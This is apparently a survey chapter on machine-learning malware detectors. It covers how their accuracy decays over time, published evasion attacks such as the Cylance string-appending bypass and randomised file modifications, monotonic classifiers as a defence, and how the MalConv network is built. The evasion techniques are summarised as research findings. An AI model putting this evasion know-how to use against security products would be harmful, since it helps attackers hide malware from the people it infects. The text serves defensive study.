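Haque and colleagues also measured which features most affected a detector's scores each month. They used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features behind it, and compared the top 100 features of consecutive months. The two lists usually had only about 18 features in common, a Jaccard distance close to 0.9. The researchers applied SHAP to just 100 apps a month, so some of this turnover is probably due to chance. On API Graph, an older dataset of apps from 2012 to 2018, the important features were more stable.

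### What twelve years did to a detector

Kamol and colleagues measured the combined effect of all this. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2013, using the reduced vocabulary of 2,390 features drawn from the same apps, then tested them, without updates, on three groups of later apps. Their collection has no apps from 2015.

| Classifier | Measure | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
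| GBDT (LightGBM) | F1 | 0.916 ± 0.055 | 0.403 ± 0.318 | 0.357 ± 0.243 |
| | ROC AUC | 0.984 ± 0.012 | 0.823 ± 0.110 | 0.840 ± 0.128 |
| Linear SVM | F1 | 0.900 ± 0.053 | 0.439 ± 0.304 | 0.333 ± 0.185 |
| | ROC AUC | 0.971 ± 0.020 | 0.739 ± 0.165 | 0.798 ± 0.113 |
| Neural network (four-layer) | F1 | 0.906 ± 0.065 | 0.431 ± 0.302 | 0.282 ± 0.169 |
| | ROC AUC | 0.974 ± 0.020 | 0.773 ± 0.134 | 0.812 ± 0.124 |
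| Neural network (Transformer) | F1 | 0.885 ± 0.065 | 0.395 ± 0.302 | 0.289 ± 0.213 |
| | ROC AUC | 0.977 ± 0.014 | 0.684 ± 0.243 | 0.824 ± 0.172 |

The 2014 column is already a test on later apps, so it is a harder starting point than a random split would be.

The spreads cover five runs and all the years in a group, and they are very wide. The middle group has only two years. If most of its spread comes from the difference between them, the GBDT scored an F1 of about 0.7 in one year and 0.1 in the other, and the average of 0.403 describes neither. The higher score almost certainly came from 2016. Haque and colleagues, whose apps come from the same archive, found a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, when Dowgin and Kuguo nearly disappeared and Dnotua became common. They also found that F1 partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, so age alone is a poor guide to how badly a detector will do.

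The neural networks lost about as much performance as the trees and the linear classifier. A more flexible classifier evidently does not help much when it uses the same outdated features. These networks did not learn their features from the files, though, so their results are not evidence of how quickly byte-level detectors go out of date.

### How much of the loss is a stale threshold?

ROC AUC fell much less than F1. For the GBDT, it fell from 0.984 to 0.823 and 0.840, so the model still ranked the malicious app above the benign one in more than four out of five pairs. F1 also depends on the threshold and on how common malware is, and both could make an ageing detector look worse than it is.

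The share of malware in these datasets strongly affects a detector's F1 score. In McNdroid, that share falls from about 40% in 2013 to about 1% in 2024 and 2025. The LAMDA collection of Haque and colleagues has 23 malicious apps and 44,640 benign ones from 2025. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would raise about 446 false alarms. Even if it caught all 23 malicious apps, its F1 would be 0.09. Better features would raise that score only if they reduced the false alarms.

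There are clear signs of a stale threshold as well. Haque and colleagues trained a GBDT on apps from 2013 and 2014 and recorded both kinds of error:

| Test apps | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The detector missed far more malware while raising fewer false alarms, so its scores had fallen and a lower threshold would have caught more. Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because benign apps behave more consistently over time. But Kamol and colleagues found that benign apps changed more than malware on some features. Another explanation is that new malware no longer contains the names to which a detector like Drebin gives large positive weights, so it scores closer to an ordinary app.

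A rough calculation can estimate how much F1 a better threshold could recover. If the scores of malicious and benign apps follow two bell curves of equal width, and a third of the apps are malicious, the best possible F1 is about 0.91 at a ROC AUC of 0.984 and about 0.68 at a ROC AUC of 0.84. The first figure is close to what Kamol and colleagues measured on the 2014 apps. Their GBDT scored an F1 of 0.357 on the apps from 2018 onwards, so on this estimate somewhat more than half of the loss came from the threshold and from the years with little malware, and the rest from worse ranking. This split could easily be off, because real scores do not follow exact bell curves and averages over eight very different years fit such a model badly.

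A detector with a ROC AUC of 0.984 ranks 1.6% of pairs of one malicious and one benign app in the wrong order, and a detector with 0.84 ranks 16% wrongly. This worse ranking is serious, and moving the threshold cannot fix it. Choosing the right threshold also requires recently labeled apps.

### Are missing features the main problem?

If detectors decay because their vocabulary lacks new names, adding those names should restore their performance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Is It Overkill?* (2023), using an experiment designed to separate the effect of new features from the effect of changes in the distribution of existing ones.

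They collected about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, about a tenth of them malware, and extracted Drebin features. They then compared three versions of a neural network. One trained on the first three months of 2015 and never changed. The other two retrained every month on the latest three months of correctly labeled apps. One of these kept the 20,000 features selected in early 2015 throughout, while the other reselected its 20,000 features each month.

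The network that never changed lost accuracy, as expected. The two retrained every month did about equally well throughout, though in later years the one with the old features was slightly ahead. The result held with half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other kinds of classifier.

Updating the features did not make the network more accurate, even though there were many new names to add. The number of distinct names seen in the apps grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app. The updated network did use the new names, giving them much larger weights than the ones they replaced. The surviving features may include many calls and permissions that Android itself defines, which barely changed in the data of Minnei and colleagues.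 Chen and colleagues suggest that existing features often capture new behaviour. For example, if ransomware starts to write ten times as many files, a feature that counts writes will increase, and the classifier only has to learn what the higher number means.

They repeated the experiment with a GBDT on the EMBER data from 2017 and 2018. New strings, mostly the names of imported and exported functions, raised the number of strings from 4.4 million to 20.7 million. Again, the fixed and updated features gave nearly the same F1, even when the classifier used only string-based features. Without retraining, F1 fell by 17% after January 2018. This overstates the effect of time, because EMBER's developers deliberately chose malware that was harder to classify for the 2018 data.

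The result weakens one version of the maintenance argument, because an outdated list of names seems to matter much less than an outdated classifier. But the experiment has limits that are relevant to the MalConv paper's version of the argument.

- Software adds new names to Drebin's vocabulary automatically. The costly expert work is repairing parsers and inventing new kinds of feature, such as EMBER's parser warnings, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether that pays off.
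- Both retrained networks received plentiful correct labels every month, which few organisations have. Chen and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. With those noisy labels its F1 was only about 0.6 to 0.7, and adding new features helped. With correct labels F1 rose above 0.8, and new features made almost no difference.
- A fixed feature set cannot help against a family that looks benign in all of its features, however often the classifier is retrained.

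The Android results of Kamol and colleagues are consistent with this. They kept both the vocabulary and the classifier from 2013, so their experiment cannot show which of the two caused the decline. Haque and colleagues drew their vocabulary from all years and still saw a steep decline. Their classifiers were trained on data from 2013 and 2014, so they could learn nothing from entries for names that did not exist in those years.

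### Twelve weeks on Windows

Detectors can also stay accurate for a while. Joyce and colleagues trained GBDTs on files that first appeared on VirusTotal in the 52 weeks ending in September 2024, and tested them on files from the next 12 weeks. The ROC AUC on Windows files was 0.998. The researchers conclude that their version 3 features resist drift over short periods, and that the classifier can detect new variants of families in its training data.

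Some detectors do worse over periods not much longer than twelve weeks. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) cites an Android classifier, trained on a year of apps, whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. The comparison is loose because the platforms and measures differ, and ROC AUC does not measure whether the decision threshold still fits.

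Joyce and colleagues had more trouble detecting malware from families that were new in the test period. They found 75 families with at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set, for a total of 2,709 files. When they combined these with the 303,000 benign test files, the precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.899. The same measure was 0.997 on the full test set, but half of that set is malware, which raises precision. A fairer comparison is with the 0.57 for files that every antivirus product had missed at first, because those files are also rare among the benign files. Files from new families therefore seem easier to detect than files that other scanners initially missed.

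The 2,709 files make up less than 1% of the malware in the test set, so missing all of them would have lowered the share of malware the detector caught by less than one percentage point.

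## How attackers exploit outdated and easily changed features

Features become less reliable as a side effect of app development and new Android versions, but malware authors also make them less reliable deliberately. How much effort this takes depends on which features the detector uses.

A feature is evidence of malice only while malware needs it and benign software mostly lacks it. In the notation of the text-message example, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of malicious and benign apps that have the feature, finding it multiplies the odds of malice by $a/b$, which was 20 with the invented training-time figures. Malware authors can't control $b$, but they can change $a$ by choosing what goes into their programs. Malware that earns money by sending text messages can't easily give up the permission to send them, but it can easily give up a server address. For that address, $a$ can fall to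 almost nothing while the detector keeps the weight it learned earlier. When $a/b$ is below 1, the feature is evidence that an app is benign, and attackers can often add such features to their malware.

### Three failures of a simple score

Suppose a detector for Android apps adds up the weights of three indicators and flags any app that scores 2.5 or more.

| Indicator | Weight | Cost to the attacker of dropping it |
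|---|---|---|
| Requests permission to send text messages | 2.0 | High, if the messages earn the money |
| Contacts a server known from an earlier family | 1.5 | Low, since another server will do |
| Starts when the phone finishes booting | 1.0 | Moderate, since the app then runs only when the user opens it |

A malicious app with all three scores 4.5, and the detector flags it. It can fail in three ways.

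**Malware does something that no feature records.** A new app covers a bank's login screen with a fake one and collects the password. The features record only that the app starts at boot, so it scores 1.0 and passes. Giving that feature more weight would not help, because many harmless apps start at boot too. An expert has to think of a feature that records the fake screen.

**Malware drops a trait that the detector relies on.** If the author of the original app moves to a new server, the score falls to 3.0 and the detector still flags the app. If the author also stops the app from starting at boot, the score falls to 2.0 and the detector no longer flags it, although it still sends the costly messages. The detector recorded message sending, the one trait this malware can't do without, but that wasn't enough on its own. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 would catch the app but would also flag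 every harmless messaging app.

**Malware adds traits that count as benign.** Linear detectors such as Drebin also have negative weights. Suppose certain traits common in well-known apps each subtract 0.6 from the score. If the attacker adds four of them to the original app, without removing anything or changing what the app does, its score falls from 4.5 to 2.1 and it passes.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

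In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry. BlackBerry (2019) explained that a parser extracts features from the file and a neural network then scores them, so the network did not learn its features from raw bytes.

Cylance's model relied too heavily on a particular set of strings, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US-sponsored body that tracks software flaws. Cylance had made some unusual design choices so that the model could also recognise approved software. An attacker could therefore make a malicious file appear benign by adding text to it, without rewriting any of its code. The researchers reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, including members of well-known families,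 while Cylance's internal tests found a 50% success rate. The CERT Coordination Center considered the effort required low at either rate.

BlackBerry replied that this was "not a universal bypass", because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product's other defences, such as script control and memory protection, might still have stopped some of the modified files when they ran, so neither percentage measures how often a real attack would have succeeded.

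The company learned of the problem on the day the researchers published it and announced a fix three days later. The fix had three parts:

- The parser gained checks for signs that somebody had manipulated the features.
- The model gained a way to detect when certain features had too much influence on the score.
- The developers removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still left attackers enough room for tampering. Its reason was that the model resembled neural networks that researchers had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars, though it acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. It also expected the researchers'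 method to work on other security products that use machine learning.

BlackBerry described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining and servicing, but retraining alone would probably not have solved this problem. As long as the strings were common in benign software and rare in malware, a new model trained on ordinary files would again have learned to treat them as evidence that a file was benign. Someone had to recognise that the feature was too easy to fake and remove it from the model.

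### Changes chosen at random

The Cylance researchers first had to find out which features mattered, but an attacker can also change a file blindly and check whether the detector still flags it. *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well this works against a GBDT trained on 100,000 files, with header fields and other features much like EMBER's. The GBDT had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on unaltered files.

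The attack software made up to 20 small changes to each file, drawn from about ten kinds meant to preserve the program's behaviour. When it picked changes at random, 13% of 200 malicious files evaded the detector. When it learned from earlier successes and failures which changes to pick, 16% did. When it could see the detector's score as well as its verdict, 14% did. The gap between 13% and 16% is about six files, which could easily be chance.

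The same team repeated the experiment with a limit of ten changes per file and a detector that had a ROC AUC of 0.993. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, counted only files that the detector had caught before the changes.

| Malware | Evasion, learned choice of changes | Evasion, random choice |
|---|---|---|
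| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox adware | 19% | 18% |

Learning which changes to make barely helped, so an attacker needs almost no skill or knowledge of the detector. A ROC AUC of 0.993 on unaltered files is weak evidence of how well the detector performs on altered ones.

Modified files evaded the detector partly because it used features, such as section names, that separate malware from benign files in the training data but have no causal connection with harm. Anderson and colleagues also point to the threshold. Developers set it high to limit false alarms, so a modified file only has to score a little below it, as the toy app did at 2.1, and doesn't have to resemble a benign file. In three of the four groups, the most common successful change was packing, which hides existing traits.

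Commercial products had similar weaknesses. Before the changes, a median of 54 of the 65 products on VirusTotal flagged the files from the mixed collection. The median fell to 26 after the learned changes and to 16 after random changes. VirusTotal does not run the complete products, so customers may have been better protected than this.

The evasion rates are probably somewhat too high, because some changes broke the malware. When the researchers ran ten of the modified files, only eight worked properly. If the same proportion of all the modified files worked, the 24% evasion rate would fall to about 19%.

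After the team retrained the model with 1,543 evasive ransomware files added to the training data, evasion on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. But the software used to modify the files left recognisable traces, such as unusual section names, and the team warned that a retrained model may learn to detect those traces. That would give little protection against attackers who used different software.

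Results like these led some researchers to avoid such features. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* tests only models that use raw bytes, because header fields are easy to change. However, byte-level detectors can also be evaded.

### Malware that every scanner missed

These experiments cover only changes that researchers thought of. For the EMBER2024 challenge set, Joyce and colleagues instead collected malware that had already evaded detection. From September 2023 to December 2024, they recorded VirusTotal verdicts on new files within 24 hours of first submission, then checked the verdicts again at least 90 days later. The challenge set consists of the 6,315 files that went from no detections to a malicious label.

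The researchers kept these files out of the training and test sets, along with any near-duplicates from the same week. But the files come from all 64 weeks of collection, so many are older than some of the training data. A detector in real use would not have the advantage of training on newer files.

On these files mixed with the benign test files, the baseline's average precision over all levels of recall, or PR AUC, was only 0.57, but the results differ a great deal by file format:

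| Format | Challenge files | PR AUC, detector trained on all formats | PR AUC, detector trained on this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 3,225 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 814 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Windows, .NET | 805 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Android | 256 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Linux | 386 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| PDF | 805 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

(The published counts by format add up to 6,291, slightly short of the stated total.)

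A detector that assigned scores at random would have a PR AUC roughly equal to the share of malware in the test, about 0.02 overall and 0.01 for Android. The Android detector's 0.24 is therefore far better than guessing, but far below the 0.99 it reached on the ordinary test set, half of which is malware.

The low Android figure for evasive malware depends partly on the detector. The detector trained on all formats had a PR AUC of 0.76 on the same apps with the same features, even though its ROC AUC was lower, at 0.87 against 0.91. PR AUC depends heavily on the files with the highest scores. If a detector catches half of the 256 malicious apps and gives equally high scores to about 400 of the 24,000 benign ones, its precision at that point is only 0.24. With so few malicious apps, a single group of similar ones could also change the result considerably.

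The set shows which files evaded detection but not why. An author may have changed a program until the scanners stopped flagging it, removed a trait the scanners relied on, or written something that no feature describes. The labels don't distinguish these cases. The initial verdicts also come from VirusTotal scans, and a security product on a user's computer might have stopped some of the files once they ran.

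Novelty alone does not seem to explain the difficulty, since the baseline's PR AUC was 0.90 on the 75 families missing from its training data. But that test probably leaves out the hardest new malware. It excluded families with fewer than ten files, and the rest got their names from antivirus verdicts, so antivirus products must have detected something in them. New families may also share code or build tools with older ones.

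### Does AI make rewriting malware cheaper?

Attackers have always been able to rewrite a program to remove its old traits, but it took work. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that AI coding tools had sped up the development of malware that changes its form from copy to copy. One program, PROMPTFLUX, uses a language model to rewrite its source code. When Google described it in November 2025, the company said it was only starting to see this kind of activity, and six months later the group still called such uses of AI "often experimental".

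It also found attackers using AI to add benign traits. Two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain decoy code that a language model probably wrote. LONGSTREAM's decoy code resembles routine administration and checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Comments in CANFAIL's code state that certain blocks are never used. Those comments would make a good feature for a detector until the attackers delete them. The findings show the decoy code's probable purpose, but not how many detectors it fooled.

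There is also evidence that the faster development has had little effect so far. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. This 3% is hard to interpret without the same share for hand-written malware, and the count misses AI-written code that shows no sign of its origin. In Unit 42's own analysis, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) argues that existing behavioural detection and analytics on users' machines stop such code, though Palo Alto Networks sells that kind of protection. The argument also concerns how programs behave, so it is weak evidence about how well static features hold up.

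### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

One defence removes the benefit of adding benign traits altogether. If a score can only rise when someone adds content to a file, then padding malware with harmless material is useless. A detector with this property is called monotonic. Write $x \le x'$ when no entry of the feature vector $x$ is larger than the same entry of $x'$. A monotonic detector then satisfies

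$$x \le x' \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) \le f(x')$$

For a linear score, it is enough that no weight is negative, because the change in the score is

$$f(x') - f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i)$$

and every term in the sum is then zero or more.

In the toy detector, this means deleting the benign traits that each subtract 0.6. The malicious app that added four of them scores 4.5 again, and the detector flags it. But a harmless messaging app that sends texts, starts at boot and has the same four benign traits now scores 3.0 instead of 0.6, which triggers a false alarm. The developer can accept that or raise the threshold to, say, 3.5. The detector would then miss the malicious app that merely moved to a new server, which also scores 3.0 and which the original detector caught. So a monotonic detector either produces more false alarms or misses more malware, and raising the threshold also makes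 the detector easier to evade by dropping traits.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to boosted trees. Monotonic classification helps only with features that attackers can easily change in one direction but not the other. The researchers reviewed 13 categories of features, including some recorded while the program ran, and kept seven in full and one in part.

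| Feature | What is easy for an attacker | What is hard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Adding ones the program never uses | Removing ones it needs | Kept |
| File operations | Adding pointless ones | Removing ones the attack depends on | Kept, with counts turned into yes-or-no steps |
| Signature of a trusted publisher | Removing it | Getting one | Kept in reverse, so that 1 means the signature is missing |
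| Packing | Starting to pack, or switching packers | Giving up packing, which hides the code | Kept as a single yes or no for any packer |
| Header data, network addresses | Changing them at will | Nothing | Dropped |

The experiments used more than a million files from 2011 to 2014. For each of five cut-off dates, the classifiers were trained on earlier files and tested on later ones. At a false positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware on average, and the monotonic one caught 61.9%. The monotonic classifier also had fewer features, so the constraint itself may account for only part of the loss.

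Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one did. They set a stricter threshold for each to keep the combined false positive rate near 1%. Together the two caught 73% of the malware. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and none of the changes the researchers considered easy would have hidden those files. An attacker might still hide the remaining 17%, which only the other classifier caught.

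Monotonic detectors also go out of date. The version trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of the malware that appeared right afterward but only 44% by June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. Over the same period, the ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%, which cut its lead from 11 percentage points to 3.

The same principle works for detectors that read raw bytes. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained MalConv and a classifier based on six-byte sequences, with and without a rule that resets negative weights to zero during training. The attacker in their tests had full knowledge of the model and could add any amount of content to a malicious file, but could not change its existing content.

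| Detector | Evasion under attack | Accuracy without attack | Malware caught without attack | Precision without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 94.1% | 97.2% | 0.913 |
| Non-negative MalConv | 0.6% | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.908 |
| Six-byte sequences | 100% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 0.926 |
| Non-negative six-byte sequences | 0% | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0.915 |

Here, too, the drop in performance came mostly from missed malware. On a test set that is half malware, these precision figures correspond to false positive rates of 8% to 9% for all four detectors. That is too many false alarms for any product, and the drop could be quite different at a realistic threshold.

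In theory no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% did. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as a slight sign of malice. Adding content to a small file replaced some of this padding, so it removed a sign of malice from the model's input and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest a simple fix, which is to force the padding to have no effect.

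Microsoft put its first monotonic models into the cloud service behind its antivirus product in late 2018 and later expanded to three. They detect less malware overall than ordinary models, so the company runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotonic models blocked malware that no other model caught. Attackers also can't test files against the models in private, because the models run in the cloud.

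These defences don't stop attackers from removing traits. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their defence and point to dynamic analysis instead. The protection also depends on experts correctly judging what is hard for attackers to change, and they don't always agree. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors would struggle to get a signature from a trusted publisher. But Microsoft's models ignore valid signatures, because criminals have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware had a valid signature.

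The assumption that imports are hard to change could be the next to fail. Incer and colleagues kept imports as features because a malware author who removes an imported function has to find another way to do the same job, which they thought was probably possible but not trivial. If a language model can do that rewriting with little effort, imports become almost as easy to change as header data.

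## How a neural network learns features from raw bytes

MalConv was the first network to learn features from the bytes of whole Windows programs. Two older methods also needed little or no expert knowledge, and their weaknesses help explain MalConv's design.

### Byte n-grams

A byte n-gram is a run of n consecutive bytes. Software lists the n-grams in the training files, keeps those that best separate malware from benign programs, and records which of them each file contains. This doesn't require parsing the files or knowing what the bytes mean.

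In *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, Kolter and Maloof (2006) trained boosted decision trees on byte n-grams. The trees detected 98% of 291 malicious programs discovered after the training files were collected, at a false positive rate of 5%. The main task is choosing which n-grams to keep, since an earlier paper by Kolter and Maloof counted more than 255 million distinct n-grams in only 3,622 programs. Their accuracy figures are probably too high because their benign files came from a clean Windows installation, and other models trained on such files learned to recognise Microsoft software.

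An n-gram feature matches only an exact sequence of bytes. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, the byte E8 means "call a function", and the next four bytes give the distance to that function. (Programmers write each byte as two characters, from 00 to FF.) Suppose a detector has learned the six-byte sequence E8 10 02 00 00 85 from a malware family, where the function is 528 bytes ahead. If the malware's author adds 16 bytes of code between the call and the function, the sequence becomes E8 20 02 00 00 85. The call still does the same thing, but the feature no longer matches.

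N-gram models also draw on a narrow part of the file. In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) found that their models got almost all their information from the PE header. Zak, Raff and Nicholas report in *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?* that n-grams mostly capture low-entropy content, such as strings and the names of imported functions, which makes it doubtful that the models learn much from code.

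### A network that reads only the header

If the header holds so much of the information, a neural network might learn directly from its bytes. In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017) took the 64 bytes of the DOS header and the 264 bytes starting at the PE header, for a total of 328 bytes from each file. The only expert knowledge they used was the length of these headers and where the DOS header stores the PE header's position.

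The network turned each byte into 16 numbers, joined these into a list of 5,248, and passed the list through four layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. For comparison, the researchers used a parsing library to extract 115 header features from the same bytes and gave them to two kinds of decision-tree classifier. They trained every model on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, half of them malicious, and tested it on three collections:

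- The company set holds further files from the same company, chosen to resemble what real computers contain.
- The public set combines programs from a clean Windows installation with malware from VirusShare, a public archive.
- The third set contains only malware, from another archive called Open Malware.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on benign files and accuracy on malware. For the malware-only set, it gives the share of malware detected.

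| Model | Input | Public set | Company set | Open Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 328 raw bytes | 90.8% | 83.7% | 89.9% |
| Extra trees | 115 parsed features | 86.4% | 80.7% | 85.5% |
| Random forest | 115 parsed features | 78.9% | 82.3% | 64.4% |
| Logistic regression | 3-grams from the same bytes | 71.2% | 77.8% | 61.5% |

The network beat the parsed features on all three sets, but on the company set it led the random forest by only 1.4 percentage points, and its ROC AUC was 0.914 against 0.912. The 115 parsed features were a weak baseline because they left out imports, strings and anything else outside the headers. N-grams from whole files reached 94.5% on the company set, so the headers alone clearly omit a lot.

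Raff and colleagues tried several parsing libraries and did not always get consistent results on malware, whose headers often break the format's rules. The network does not use a parser, so it avoids this problem.

This design works because a given header field is nearly always in the same place, so the first layer can learn a separate weight for each position. The rest of a program has no fixed layout. The researchers also tried a recurrent network, which reads one byte at a time and can handle inputs of any length. It was less accurate on all three sets and took 11 days to train, compared with less than an hour for the other network. That made it too slow to use on millions of bytes.

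### MalConv, layer by layer

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* solves the layout problem with MalConv, a convolutional network that applies the same small set of weights to every part of the input. The table shows how the data shrinks as a file passes through the network.

| Step | What it produces for one file |
|---|---|
| Input | Up to 2,000,000 bytes |
| Embedding | 8 numbers for each byte |
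| Gated convolution | 128 numbers for each of 4,000 windows |
| Global max pooling | 128 numbers |
| Final layers | One score |

**Embedding.** The network replaces each byte value with eight numbers from a table, which it adjusts during training. Byte values are codes, so neighbouring values don't necessarily have similar meanings, but using the values 0 to 255 directly would treat them as similar. For example, 116 is the letter "t" in text, but in machine code it is a jump taken if two things are equal. The next value, 117, is "u" in text and a jump taken if they are not equal in code. The table has 257 rows, one for each byte value and one for a special symbol that marks the end of the file.

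**Gated convolution.** A filter is a set of weights that covers 500 bytes at once. It multiplies the 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers in its window by its weights and adds up the results. It then moves 500 bytes along and repeats this, so a file of 2,000,000 bytes has 4,000 windows that do not overlap. MalConv has two sets of 128 filters, A and B, and the second acts as a gate on the first:

$$h_{t,k} = A_{t,k} \cdot \sigma(B_{t,k})$$

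Here $t$ is the window, $k$ is the filter, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which also turns a GBDT's total into a score between 0 and 1. If filter A gives 3 for some window and filter B gives 2, the gate is $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and the result is $3 \times 0.88 = 2.64$. If B gives −4, the gate is about 0.02 and the result falls to about 0.05. The second set of filters can switch off a response from the first when the rest of the window makes it irrelevant.

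**Global max pooling.** For each filter, the network keeps only the largest result from any window:

$$z_k = \max_t \, h_{t,k}$$

Taking each filter's maximum over all windows makes location matter less, which is useful because the linker can place the parts of a PE file in almost any order. It also preserves the signal from a single telling region. Suppose a filter gives 5 for one malicious window and 0.1 for the other 3,999. The maximum is 5, but the average is 0.101, almost the same as the 0.100 for a file without that window. Malware hidden in an otherwise ordinary program produces a similar pattern, and the researchers found that average pooling did worse.

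The 128 maxima are the learned features. The final layers combine them into a maliciousness score, much as a classifier would with a hand-crafted feature vector. The maxima record how strongly each filter responded, but not where, how often or in what order.

The result is sure to stay the same only if a region moves by a multiple of 500 bytes, because the windows then divide it exactly as before. After any other move, the windows divide the region at different places, which can change the result. Sections of a PE file usually start at multiples of 512 bytes, so the windows usually divide a section differently after it moves. This probably helps to explain why later researchers got better results with a window width and step of 512 bytes.

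### How training shapes the filters

The weights start out random. The network scores a file, and the training algorithm compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights so that the error would have been smaller. Max pooling decides which windows take part, because only the winning window for each filter affects the score:

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_{t,k}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if window } t \text{ gave the maximum} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

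When a malicious file gets too low a score, such as 0.3, the algorithm strengthens the responses that pushed the score up and weakens those that pushed it down. If one kind of window often produces a filter's strongest response in malicious files and rarely occurs in benign ones, these small corrections add up and the filter becomes specialised in detecting it. The corrections cancel out if the window is just as common in benign files.

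A translation network gets an error signal for every word, while MalConv gets only one label for up to two million bytes, and at most 128 windows per file contribute to the correction. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training files and does badly on new ones, was a problem in every design the researchers tried. Their best remedy was a penalty called DeCov, which discourages units in the last hidden layer from duplicating each other. It raised accuracy on the public set from 83.3% to 88.1%, but ROC AUC only from 0.984 to 0.985. The penalty therefore mostly made the decision threshold fit better and did little to improve how the network ranked files.

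### What did not work

Image recognition had moved towards networks with many layers of narrow filters, so the MalConv researchers first tried this design, with up to 13 layers, but accuracy only fell. Memory was a large part of the problem. If 128 filters moved through a 2,000,000-byte file one byte at a time, they would produce 256 million numbers, or about a gigabyte, which the training algorithm has to store until it has computed the corrections. With steps of 500 bytes, the same filters produce 512,000 numbers, or about two megabytes. Deep networks could use less memory by shrinking the data sharply after each layer, but this stopped them from learning well.

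Another idea was to train on pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes, each with the label of the whole file. These models reached accuracies of up to 95% on the training data but only 65% to 80% on new data. Most of a malicious program is code that benign programs also contain, so most pieces had a misleading label and the network could fit them only by memorising them. On average, only one in ten of these models learned anything usable.

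Some researchers turn a program into a greyscale image, with one pixel per byte, and use a network designed for photographs. The MalConv paper rejects this approach because the image's width is arbitrary. Two bytes that are vertically adjacent in the image may be hundreds of positions apart in the file and need not be related. Rescaling the image would also average byte values, even though they are codes rather than quantities.

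Surprisingly, MalConv failed when trained with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each layer's outputs during training to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its accuracy was at best 60% on the training files and 50% on the test files, where 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers rebuilt the network in four software frameworks to rule out a bug and got the same result. They suggest that the technique depends on outputs being spread around a single peak, whereas the mix of text, code, tables and images in a program produces several peaks.

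That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because batch normalisation worked in the PE-header network, whose input bytes also mix several kinds of data. One difference is that each position in the header nearly always holds the same kind of data from file to file, while a MalConv filter is applied to every kind.

### Results and cost

The MalConv paper uses the same company and public test sets as the header network. After the first experiment, the researchers got a larger training set of about 2 million files from the same company.

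| Training files | Detector | Public set: accuracy | Public set: ROC AUC | Company set: accuracy | Company set: ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | MalConv | 88.1% | 0.985 | 89.6% | 0.958 |
| 400,000 | Byte n-grams | 87.0% | 0.984 | 92.5% | 0.979 |
| 400,000 | PE-header network | 90.8% | 0.977 | 83.7% | 0.914 |
| 2 million | MalConv | 94.0% | 0.981 | 90.9% | 0.982 |
| 2 million | Byte n-grams | 82.6% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.970 |

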